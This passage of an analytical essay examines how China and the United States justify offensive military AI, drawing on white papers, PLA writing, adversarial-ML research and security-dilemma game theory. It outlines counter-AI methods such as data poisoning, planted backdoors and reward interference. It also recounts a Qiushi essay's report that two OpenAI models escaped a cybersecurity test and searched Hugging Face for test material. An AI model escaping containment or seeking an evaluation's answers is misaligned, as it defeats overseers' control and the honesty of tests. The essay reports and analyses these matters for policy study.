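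Two years later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs addressed AI in *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which it submitted to the Geneva talks on conventional weapons. The ministry called on all countries, "especially major countries", to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It accepted that countries would develop advanced weapons and strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities", but said that military AI must never become a tool for starting a war or pursuing hegemony. It also said that relevant weapons should stay under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time.

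The position paper's limits do not rule out AI for attack. A country may build an autonomous drone that hunts radars if the purpose is legitimate defence, a term the ministry did not define. The paper also condemns only an "absolute" lead, one so large that the other side cannot respond, and permits a smaller one. By that standard, a Chinese official can object to Hegseth's "Military AI Dominance" while supporting almost everything the PLA is doing.

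In April 2025, the ministry repeated the phrase in a submission to the United Nations and explained its reasoning more clearly. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025), it asked countries strengthening their own defences to avoid "undermining the legitimate security interests of others". It also warned of misunderstanding, miscalculation and an arms race. This comes close to describing the security dilemma, and few American strategy documents contain anything like it. But the ministry addressed the advice to other countries and gave no example of a Chinese programme that might worry a neighbour.

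The fullest official statement came in November 2025, in the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It blamed much of the world's insecurity on "a certain country" that seeks "absolute strategic superiority". This is almost certainly the United States, as the paper describes a country that has strengthened alliances in the Asia-Pacific, placed intermediate-range missiles there and withdrawn from arms control agreements. The paper added that missile defence and the military use of AI, space and cyberspace were threatening strategic stability by changing the relationship between offence and defence.

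The office came closest to openly justifying offence when it discussed cyber operations. It described China as a long-standing victim of foreign spying and attacks, and said the country was responding by improving its ability to detect intrusions, trace their source and deter cyber conflict, and by seeking "greater cyber counterbalance ability". That phrase probably includes the ability to hit back, because detecting an intrusion does not by itself counterbalance anyone. The white paper does not describe what a counterbalancing operation would involve or when it would begin.

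The office also objected to bringing military alliances into cyberspace in the name of "cybersecurity cooperation", and gave the stationing of cyber forces in the Asia-Pacific as an example. This closely resembles the American hunt-forward missions. The Americans and their hosts regard these missions as plainly defensive, while Beijing may see one as an American unit establishing itself in a neighbouring country's network, and both views can be held in good faith.

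The office began its passage on AI by writing that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". It wrote that China builds its military AI according to its defence needs and "global military revolution trends". Following a trend differs from racing only if the follower would stop at some point. The United States does much to set the trend in military AI, so a Chinese force that keeps up with that trend will speed up whenever the Americans do.

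In the nuclear section of the same white paper, the office claimed "utmost restraint" in the size of China's nuclear forces and repeated the promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, observed that the document gives little explanation for China's large and continuing nuclear build-up. A foreign reader who notices that gap will probably doubt the assurances on AI as well.

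Chinese officials reply that openness about intentions and policies matters most, and that each state should decide for itself how much more to reveal. This position suits the weaker side, which has more to lose if a rival learns exactly what capabilities it has. But it does little to ease the security dilemma, because a rival cannot check intentions.

### Dong Jun and the *Qiushi* essay

Defence Minister Dong Jun was milder in September 2026, when he opened the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, China's annual security conference. He called for dialogue on AI, space and the deep sea, with shared risk assessment and rule-making, according to china.com (2026). The Portuguese outlet Executive Digest (2026) reported him as saying that countries should "prepare before it rains". In a sterner part of the speech, he urged vigilance against hegemonism and militarism (Xinhua, 2026).

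Dong named no American weapon or doctrine. AsiaOne's *China defence minister urges nations to curb regressive historical trends* (2026) attributes the veiled criticism mainly to China's quarrel with Japan, and notes that President Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States a week later. Dong's restraint may therefore reflect the timing of the visit more than Chinese policy. The day before the speech, Treasury Secretary Bessent had told Congress that limiting other countries' access to advanced chips was important, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead*. Dong warned against a "zero-sum mindset".

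On the eve of the forum, Xie Siqiang (2026), of the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote in the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgement and that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. These concerns are an argument for dialogue because they might lead an army to prefer that both sides slow down, whereas fear of falling behind makes it want to move faster.

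The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much stronger version of the second worry on 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The editors evidently wanted people to read the passage, because they republished a shorter version on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November.

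Qing Yuan also said that criminals had used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and warned that automated command systems leave commanders less time to decide, so a mistake by an algorithm could quickly widen a war. Qing Yuan argued that the great powers should cooperate because no country can manage such risks alone.

The United States and China are not cooperating, and Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" that treat AI as a security matter and repeatedly impose export controls. The resulting loss of trust has made it hard to work together on controlling military AI. The essay suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. A sceptic could say that this postpones the most important talks while China keeps building military AI. A sympathetic reader could answer that governments which cannot yet cooperate on flood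 forecasts are unlikely to open their weapons laboratories.

The July essay *Who Should Take the Blame for AI Possibly Going Out of Control?* (2026), on the journal's website, is more critical of the United States. Zhong Yan recounts how two OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for material about the test. The essay compares them to a pupil who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong Yan blames the American preference for letting the market lead, with little attention to safety.

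The same danger therefore supports arguments both for working with the United States and for faulting it. Neither writer mentions the PLA's own AI or asks whether a Chinese laboratory testing a model's hacking skills could have the same accident. *Qiushi* is a good source on what the Party wants its officials to think about governance, but a poor one on what the armed forces are buying.

### Intelligentized warfare and counter-AI

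The PLA divides modern war into three stages. Mechanized war depended on engines and armour, and informatized war on networks and precision weapons. In the next stage, which the PLA calls *intelligentized warfare*, AI shapes how forces find targets, make decisions and strike. For example, drones in a swarm might search an area, share what they detect and divide up the targets while an officer supervises from a distance.

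If an enemy relies on software to make judgements, that software becomes a target. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, an American survey of Chinese military writing, opens with an exercise at Zhurihe, a large training base in Inner Mongolia. At night, the Blue Force, which plays the enemy in Chinese exercises, fired on the Red Force's artillery and seemed to destroy it. When Blue began moving to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its firing units.

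The Red commander had spread decoy guns across the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified them as real. By shooting at them, Blue revealed its own positions, which Red's guns then attacked.

This is active defence on a small scale, since Blue fired first and Red's counterattack did the damage. But decoys are equally useful to an army hiding preparations for an attack. Blue was a Chinese unit with Chinese equipment, so the result is weak evidence of how American targeting software would perform. Armies also tend to publicise exercises that went well.

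*PLA Daily* has described counter-AI as a simultaneous attack on what an AI system learns, how it reasons, and the machines it runs on.

Attacks on *data* make the system misidentify what it detects. A unit can coat a truck so that it reflects radar like a different vehicle, add heat sources, or imitate another engine's vibration. It can also flood the enemy with junk data or slip corrupted examples into the system's training data.

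Attacks on *algorithms* exploit how an AI system reaches its conclusions. Some systems learn by pursuing a reward, a score for doing what their designers want. An attacker who can interfere with that reward may make a search drone keep circling an empty valley.

PLA writers use "hard kill" for physical attacks on *computing power*, such as a missile or cyber strike on a data centre. A "soft kill" fills the area with electromagnetic noise and false signals, so that the enemy uses up its limited computing power processing useless data.

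Some of these methods are easier than others to reconcile with a promise to strike second. An army can paint its trucks in peacetime without touching anyone else's property, and it can start jamming after the first enemy shot. A 2024 study by PLA researchers, summarised by Defense One, lists data pollution and hidden backdoors among the soft-kill techniques. But somebody usually has to plant a backdoor, the kind of hidden fault that BadNets demonstrated, before the system enters service, quite possibly years before any war. A state that has sworn to attack only in response would therefore have to plant the fault before the attack that was meant to justify it. The official papers do not address this problem.

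The PLA also trains against deception. In 2023, an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 Chinese study proposed a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. Making a system harder to deceive is usually defensive work, but this method would help a weapon reach its target.

Chinese officers also worry about their own side's software, and an American officer would find little to dispute in their views. *PLA Daily* has warned commanders against depending on technology and absorbing biases from AI training data. It recommends war games with deliberately bad advice, so that officers practise overruling the AI. In 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei argued for tight limits on AI in war and for leaving life-and-death decisions to people.

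### What Chinese experts wrote between 2016 and 2020

Official papers are written partly for show, so articles that specialists write for each other might be a better source. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a 2020 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 58 Chinese journal articles written between 2016 and 2020 by PLA officers, defence-industry engineers and academics at leading universities.

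Most of these experts expected AI to make it easier to find and hit targets, and to make war between nuclear powers more likely. They feared miscalculation and losing the ability to retaliate. As examples, they named an American anti-ship missile with AI guidance, the AGM-158C, and software that automatically finds and exploits flaws in networks. Either might overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose the command system or leave too little time to respond.

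One would expect these fears from a security-seeking state that has promised not to strike first, but also from an expansionist state that planned to seize Taiwan and expected the US Navy to intervene. The articles therefore do not show which kind of state China is.

CSET also found that the experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans worried about a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. The experts often cited the gap with the United States as a reason for China to speed up its research and spend more on intelligent weapons.

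The need for funding partly explains why Chinese researchers present offensive AI as a response to the United States. An engineer who wants a grant has good reason to say that the Americans are ahead, and American engineers say the same about China. Defense One warns of a growing "deception gap" that could leave US forces behind. Such exaggeration has much the same effect on budgets whether it is sincere or self-interested.

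CSET advised Washington to avoid arms racing and reduce the risk of escalation, but also to hold back the PLA by restricting its access to data, skilled people and advanced chips. Six years later, Qing Yuan listed export controls as a main reason the great powers could not cooperate on military AI.

The gap those articles described has since narrowed. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), the Chinese commentator Zhou Li reported that Beijing's Moonshot had placed fourth among 189 models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He added that GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, had scored 84.5 on part of CyberGym, beating leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CyberGym tests skill at finding software flaws, which is the first step in both repairing and exploiting them.

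Zhou presents the results as evidence of an accelerating contest in which the leading countries all want to seize the "commanding heights" of future development. He does not conclude that a smaller gap justifies less urgency, though it ought to if the gap justified working faster in 2020.

### Three Chinese papers on attacking AI

Chinese technical researchers are among the world's most productive in studying how to deceive AI systems, and they rarely describe this work as a response to the United States. Three papers from different kinds of institution show the range of reasons they give.

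Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, published *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* in 2018. An attacker usually fools an image classifier by altering a picture in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The altered picture often fools only the model used to make it. Dong's team let each step carry over some of the direction of the previous ones. This steadied the process and produced pictures that also fooled models whose inner workings the team had not seen. The method won both attack contests at a leading machine-learning conference in 2017.

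The researchers justified the work much as American academics do, as a way "to evaluate the robustness of deep learning models before they are deployed". That is a good reason, but an army facing foreign drones cannot inspect their software, so it would also want an attack that carries over to models it has not seen.

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) is by Jiakai Wang and colleagues at Beihang University, which has long-standing ties to the defence industry. They designed patterns for the surface of a vehicle that draw the software's attention elsewhere but look natural enough that people do not notice them. They began with the threat that such patterns pose to real systems, then set out to overcome the weakness of existing attacks. The work still has a protective purpose, but most of the effort goes into improving the disguise.

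In *FCA: Learning a 3D Full-coverage Vehicle Camouflage* (2022), a team that included researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences covered an entire vehicle with a computed pattern. Earlier attacks on detectors used a flat patch, which failed when the camera was far away, saw the vehicle from another angle or saw only part of it. In the abstract, the team justified the work only by these failings and did not claim that it would help build safer detectors.

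Hiding a vehicle from drones is about as defensive as an attack on software can be, and the three papers are as public as their American counterparts. But a paper's justification for itself reveals little. The paper that is most open about its military purpose describes the least alarming use, while the Tsinghua team had the best protective reason but produced the more general weapon.

Chinese companies market similar skills as protection. Tencent runs a team that attacks large AI models to find their faults. RealAI, which grew out of Tsinghua, sells software that generates inputs meant to fool a customer's model. According to Defense One's survey, these tools also give their makers practice in attacking other people's models.

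### Catching up, encirclement and absolute advantage

The justifications in American texts have Chinese counterparts, but the emphasis differs.

| Justification | The Chinese version | Examples | When the work could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Officially rejected, though a tactical first strike may count as a counterattack | Peng and Yao | When Beijing sees no threat to its territory |
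| Parity | Catch up with the United States and keep up with changes in war | 2019 white paper, experts in the CSET study | When the gap closes |
| Testing one's own systems | Find faults in Chinese models before others do | Tsinghua team, Tencent, RealAI | When the systems hold up |
| Deterrence | Be able to "counterbalance" a stronger cyber power | 2025 white paper | When the stronger power is convinced |
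| Dominance | Officially rejected as "absolute military advantage" | Some PLA writing | Never |

Chinese officials and researchers justify offensive AI mainly as a way to reach parity with the United States. Catching up is easier to defend than staying ahead, because it has an end point and the other side could in principle accept the result. But the end point keeps moving as long as Washington insists on a lead, and each government can cite the other's statements as proof that it has no choice.

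Like American officials, Chinese officials fear foreign hackers inside their ports and power grids. They also write about encirclement by alliances, bases and missiles close to their coast, a concern with no real equivalent in the American texts. Much of what they say they are responding to is therefore not AI. An agreement that limited AI weapons on both sides but left American missiles in the western Pacific would remove only part of Beijing's stated reason for building AI weapons.

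US alliances in Asia exist partly because Japan, the Philippines and others fear China. If their fear is justified, encirclement results from Chinese conduct and cannot also excuse it, which would support the deterrence model. Chinese officials reply that Washington encouraged those fears to preserve its position in Asia.

Opposition to absolute advantage is the most distinctive Chinese contribution. It also requires the least of Beijing, because a state that is behind gives up nothing by condemning superiority. American officials condemned rivals' build-ups too, without promising to forgo a lead of their own. The test of the Chinese position would be whether officials still opposed seeking a decisive edge in a field where China was clearly ahead.

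Some Chinese officials and military writers already describe the aim as leading or winning. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In his report to the 2022 Party Congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" in a passage about being able to "win local wars". Some PLA writers argue that a modern military must win command of intelligence, as earlier ones sought command of the sea or the air. This goal is hard to reconcile with renouncing absolute advantage, because a force with such command denies it to its opponent.

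Diplomats wrote the papers that renounce it, while officers wrote the articles about command. Every army trains to win, so the contrast does not prove that the diplomats are insincere. But an American analyst predicting how the PLA would use AI will sensibly give more weight to what officers tell each other than to the diplomats' papers, just as a Chinese analyst will give more weight to Hegseth's memo than to American speeches about responsible AI.

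## Three readings of the rivalry: a spiral, a real threat, or a race made at home

Washington and Beijing each say that their offensive AI work responds to the other's. If both are right, the rivalry is a spiral. If only one is right, the other is a real threat. The claim may also be mostly untrue of both, because officials, military officers and companies have domestic reasons to want a race. Each view has serious supporters, and the policies that follow from them barely overlap.

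### The spiral

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar, applied the security dilemma to hacking in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. States break into foreign networks partly to defend their own, but a state that discovers an intruder has to plan for an attack. The defend forward doctrine raises this problem, and AI makes it worse. To learn what a rival's newest model can do, a spy needs access to it, and enough access to read the test results may also be enough to copy the model or corrupt its training data.

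In 2020 Buchanan listed the effect of machine learning on strategic stability as an open question in CSET's *A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. He then joined the Biden White House. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI politics publication Transformer, he was among the people behind the chip export controls of October 2022. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said events had confirmed his 2021 view of AI's importance to national security. So a leading theorist of the security dilemma helped bring in a policy that Chinese writers now cite as a main cause of mistrust. This is not a contradiction, because an official can know how a step will look to the other side and still think it worth taking.

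The hardest of Herz's conditions for a security dilemma to establish here is that everyone ends up less safe. Xiao supports it with the Reagan National Defense Survey and the Munich Security Report 2025, which found widespread insecurity. But people had other reasons to feel insecure that year, including the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, which Xiao also mentions.

Chemical weapons in the First World War are a clearer case. Scharre (2021) recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that Germany developed them partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered and neither army gained much. Scharre thinks AI could similarly speed up war with little gain to either side. As deputy defence secretary, Robert Work asked what the United States should do if a rival handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if they decided badly. A general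 who would prefer to keep people in charge might then automate too, to keep up.

In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kot (2025) explains why the fear extends to civilian AI. Jervis asked whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Kot asks whether they can tell civilian from military technology, and argues that the answer depends on the country as well as the technology. A company that makes image-recognition software looks harmless if it can refuse its government and the army buys from other suppliers, but it looks like part of the army if officials can direct private firms and the civilian and military industries share engineers and research.

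Kot uses this idea to explain American export policy. From the 1990s the United States generally allowed sales to civilian buyers in China and refused those that would directly and significantly help the military. As Xi Jinping's government drew companies and the armed forces closer together, American officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian and military buyers apart, as the policy required, and in 2022 they restricted advanced chips for the whole country. They said they were targeting the Chinese military. An industry expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier such rules would have sounded like an act of war. Both could be right, because a government that cannot separate military from civilian buyers will end up restricting both.

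The thesis rests on one case, and Kot concedes that the usual contrast between American free markets and Chinese state capitalism is partly false. Beijing can apply the same test to the United States, where a Chinese analyst would also struggle to separate Silicon Valley from the Pentagon. Hegseth wants three million military and civilian staff to use commercial American models, and Transformer reports that the software company Palantir has won defence contracts worth up to 10 billion dollars.

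### A worked example

Suppose Washington and Beijing must each decide whether to field an AI system that finds and exploits flaws in the other's military networks. The numbers below are invented, but the outcomes are ranked as in Rousseau's stag hunt. Each number is the value of an outcome to Washington, and Beijing's values are the same with the names swapped.

| | Beijing restrains | Beijing arms |
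|---|---|---|
| **Washington restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **Washington arms** | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that Beijing shows restraint. On average, restraint is worth 3*p* to Washington, and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. If Washington thinks *p* is below one half, it will arm, even though the outcome it most prefers is that neither side arms.

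The threshold for *p* rises as the outcome of restraining alone gets worse. If restraining alone were worth −2 instead of 0, *p* would have to be at least three-quarters. Jervis recounts that American advisers debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how bad that outcome would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

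Washington cannot observe *p*, so it has to estimate it from its beliefs about Beijing. Suppose it starts out 60 per cent confident that Beijing is a security seeker, and assumes that an expansionist would always arm. If it then learns that Beijing has fielded the system, how far its confidence should fall depends on how likely a security seeker would be to field it too.

In a hypothetical set of 100 possible Beijings, 60 are security seekers and 40 are expansionists. All 40 expansionists arm. If Washington thinks a security seeker would be frightened enough of the United States to arm 80 per cent of the time, then 48 of the 60 arm as well. Security seekers therefore make up 48 of the 88 armed Beijings, so when Washington sees Beijing arm, its confidence that it faces a security seeker falls from 60 to about 55 per cent. Proposing mutual restraint is still narrowly worthwhile, provided a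 security seeker would accept and keep to the offer more than nine times in ten.

Now suppose Washington is sure that it threatens nobody and assumes that Beijing knows this. It would then expect a security seeker to have little reason to arm, and perhaps to do so only 30 per cent of the time. That gives 18 armed security seekers alongside the 40 expansionists, so Washington's confidence that Beijing is a security seeker drops to about 31 per cent. Even if every security seeker would accept an offer, those odds are too poor, and Washington arms. Beijing acts the same way in both cases, but Washington responds differently because it has a different view of how it looks to Beijing.

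The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a formal model of this kind of second-guessing in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). In the model, neither state knows what the other wants or how frightened it is. Kydd found that a build-up should make a rival more suspicious even if the rival reasons perfectly well. Confidence falls from 60 to 55 per cent even without the blind spot described in the handout, and falls further when leaders assume that everyone can see they mean no harm.

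Beijing gains nothing by calling its system defensive, because a security seeker would say so truthfully and an expansionist could say so without penalty. If all 88 armed Beijings use the word, 48 of them are still security seekers, so the share stays at 55 per cent. In the other case it stays at 31. The label carries information only if some expansionists would not use it. If one expansionist in ten did not, the shares would rise only to 57 and 33 per cent. Before the First World War, Kaiser Wilhelm II told a British newspaper that Germany was building its fleet against the Japanese, which, as Kydd notes, only made relations with Britain worse.

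Kydd argued that tragic spirals between two security-seeking states are probably a small share of conflicts, particularly when states are well informed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, are less sure. Their model lets the two states interact repeatedly and adds the chance that one mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one, which they suspect is more common in covert and cyber operations.

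Suppose an American team searches a partner's network for intruders, and Beijing mistakes this for preparation to attack and plants its own tools in response. If both sides know about the mistake, the Americans can excuse the reaction, and two states that want only security eventually learn to trust each other. If only Beijing knows what it thought it saw, the Americans see an unprovoked intrusion and respond to it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the two can then stay in conflict permanently. Making such mistakes rarer does not remove the danger, because each apparent attack then becomes more convincing. The states in their model care only about the current round, however, and governments that plan ahead would have more reason to try to break the pattern.

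### The real threat

A hawk can accept all of this arithmetic but start from 20 per cent instead of 60. At that figure, no offer of restraint is worth making, and it hardly matters whether the rival armed out of fear. Much of the disagreement between the spiral model and the deterrence model is about which starting figure is right.

American hawks see China as a real threat because of Taiwan, Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure and one-party rule. In *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison gave an early warning that China might overtake the United States in applying AI, and argued that AI was an "existential priority" for the Communist Party. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a group of allied democracies should advance quickly while limiting their rivals'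 access to chips. Transformer describes the plan as a carrot and a stick, because authoritarian states could share AI's economic benefits if they moved towards democracy, or else face a stronger, AI-equipped military alliance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most ambitious case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to decide who holds power in the world, and feared that a dictatorship that had it could rule permanently. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its AI reliable, whereas a country level with its rival cannot. With such a lead, Washington could negotiate safety rules for everyone from a position of strength.

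Chinese hawks can make the same argument, with the United States as the expansionist power. They can point to American alliances and missiles, and to a White House AI plan that opens with a race for "global dominance". An official in Beijing who sees American technology controls as containment will suspect that the United States offers dialogue to lock in its lead, and that Chinese restraint would bring more controls.

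Each side's case partly depends on what it counts as the status quo. At the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said American policy on Taiwan had not changed but China's had. Wei Fenghe, then China's defence minister, blamed supporters of Taiwanese independence and outside forces. Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat the exchange as an example of misunderstanding. A hawk would say the two men understood each other well and wanted incompatible things. A state that would be content once it had Taiwan is a security seeker under Beijing's view of the status quo and an expansionist under Washington's, and better communication does not settle which view is right.

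Some Chinese scholars partly agree with the hawks. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026), of Peking University, writes that the predicament is "not simply" a security dilemma, because both countries hope to use new technology to change the status quo in their own favour. Chinese officials do not usually concede that China is also seeking an advantage. Qi expects the situation to be worse than an ordinary security dilemma, and warns that the two countries could win the race but lose their security.

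A state may also have good reason to arm against a rival it does not think especially wicked. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser pointed out that Jervis's definition does not explain why making a rival less secure is bad, since doing so might deter the rival. As Scharre summarises Glaser, competing is sometimes rational even though the other side will arm in response, and in other circumstances restraint or arms control serves a state better.

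Glaser suggests that a state that really only seeks security could show this by agreeing to limits on arms, holding back unilaterally, or shifting to forces that are mainly useful for defence. Kydd adds that a concession must give up enough military value that an expansionist would not make it too, but not so much that even a security seeker would not dare to.

In the example, suppose Beijing gives up a particular system, and Washington thinks a security seeker would do this half the time but an expansionist only one time in ten. Washington's confidence that Beijing is a security seeker would rise from 31 per cent to about 69, enough to make restraint worth trying. If expansionists would give the system up just as often, it would stay at 31 per cent. Kydd later found conditions under which two security seekers can use a first round of restraint to reach peace in the second, even if they begin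 with deep mistrust.

Real gestures that pass the test are harder to find. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. But Nvidia wanted the sales, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to push China to make its own. An expansionist might do the same for either reason, so the decision is a weak signal to Beijing.

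China has the opposite problem. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which an arms race would be expensive, are especially likely to hold back to show good intentions. But Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips than American ones, so if they do not race towards superintelligence, an American hawk can say that they would if they had the chips.

Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest on the period before the United States wins. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then either frighten China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it without unbearable losses. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that China could hardly miss an American project of that size, given its power use, buildings, suppliers and staff. If superintelligence would be decisive, China would have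 a strong motive to attack the project or steal its results, and theft would erase the American lead.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that a hurried race could produce AI that nobody controls. If Washington therefore rated the outcome in which both sides arm at −1 instead of 1, arming would be worth 3*p* − 1 and restraint 3*p*, so no amount of suspicion would justify arming. Aschenbrenner could reply that restraint merely leaves China to cause the disaster alone. Arming would then be justified only if American participation made a disaster less likely than it would be with a Chinese programme alone. He believed it would, but Rendall and colleagues doubt it because the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether such systems are aligned.

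### A race made at home

Scharre tested the idea of an AI arms race against military budgets. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 per cent and can grow as much as 25. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research in fiscal 2020 at 5 billion dollars, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre concluded that there was no arms race, although he thought there was a security dilemma.

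His figures are out of date. Transformer, which counts differently, reports that the Pentagon's AI request grew from roughly 800 million dollars in 2021 to 1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year. But Wallace's test applies to the whole military budget, and AI was still a tiny part of it. AI spending is also hard to measure because AI is built into so many other things, and most of the investment comes from private companies that are not making weapons.

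Wallace's definition also requires that the growth come from the competition itself and not from forces inside each country. Several writers think domestic forces explain much of what people call the AI race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this line and agree that China does not yet appear to be racing. They think some promoters believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat, as interest groups with privileged information have done before.

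Transformer's article, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes Beijing's own plans. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches people at most mental work. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The only statement on general AI in the five-year plan released in March 2026 is that China will "explore development paths" for it. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led dash for AGI would probably require.

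American companies have cited competition with China to seek public money and to argue against regulation. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* account that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

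The same rivalry can justify opposite policies. Anthropic has used it to argue for stricter export controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both arguments could be sincere, but when people can cite a threat to support whatever policy suits them, their conclusions are poor evidence about the threat.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the claim that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The claim depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri disputes: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation badly, and that moving faster makes a country safer. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, which is evidence against the first. Abiri finds officials and firms in both countries making the claim,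 and thinks it survives because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories.

Military safety standards are under similar pressure. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that American engineers developed formal limits on nuclear risk during an actual arms race with the Soviet Union. AI companies now invoke a supposed race with China to justify looser standards. The Cold War safety record was worse than this suggests, since open-air nuclear tests exposed many people to fallout. Still, the comparison shows that having a dangerous rival does not by itself require a country to abandon safety limits.

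Armed forces can also cut corners to meet ordinary deadlines, even when no enemy is about to field a better weapon. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later contributed to a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

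Jervis noted that states content with what they have will find it especially hard to cooperate if a military-industrial complex makes them value arms for their own sake. In the worked example, suppose contracts and votes make arming worth half a point more to American leaders, whatever Beijing does. To hold back, they would then need to be 75% sure that Beijing would not arm, up from 50%. If arming were worth more than one extra point, they would arm even if they were certain that Beijing would not.

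There are good objections to this view. A company can profit from a warning that is true, and selling protection against a threat does not mean causing it. Amodei and Aschenbrenner may believe their own warnings. Sceptics also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, was involved in the events it describes, having supported think tanks and placed AI staff in government offices during the Biden years.

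A more serious weakness is that the evidence about Beijing comes mostly from its civilian plans. A strategy for factories and hospitals is weak evidence of what the PLA is buying, and Chinese officers write at length about winning intelligentized wars. The race to superintelligence could be largely an American invention while the competition in drones, cyber weapons and counter-AI is real.

The story of a US–China AI race can have real effects even if it is false. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American worries about anyone misusing AI narrowed, around 2021 and 2022, to a worry about China, and how the government responded by promoting American AGI and slowing China down. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may start racing because Americans insist that it already is. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai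 when the White House released its AI Action Plan in 2025. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### What each reading predicts

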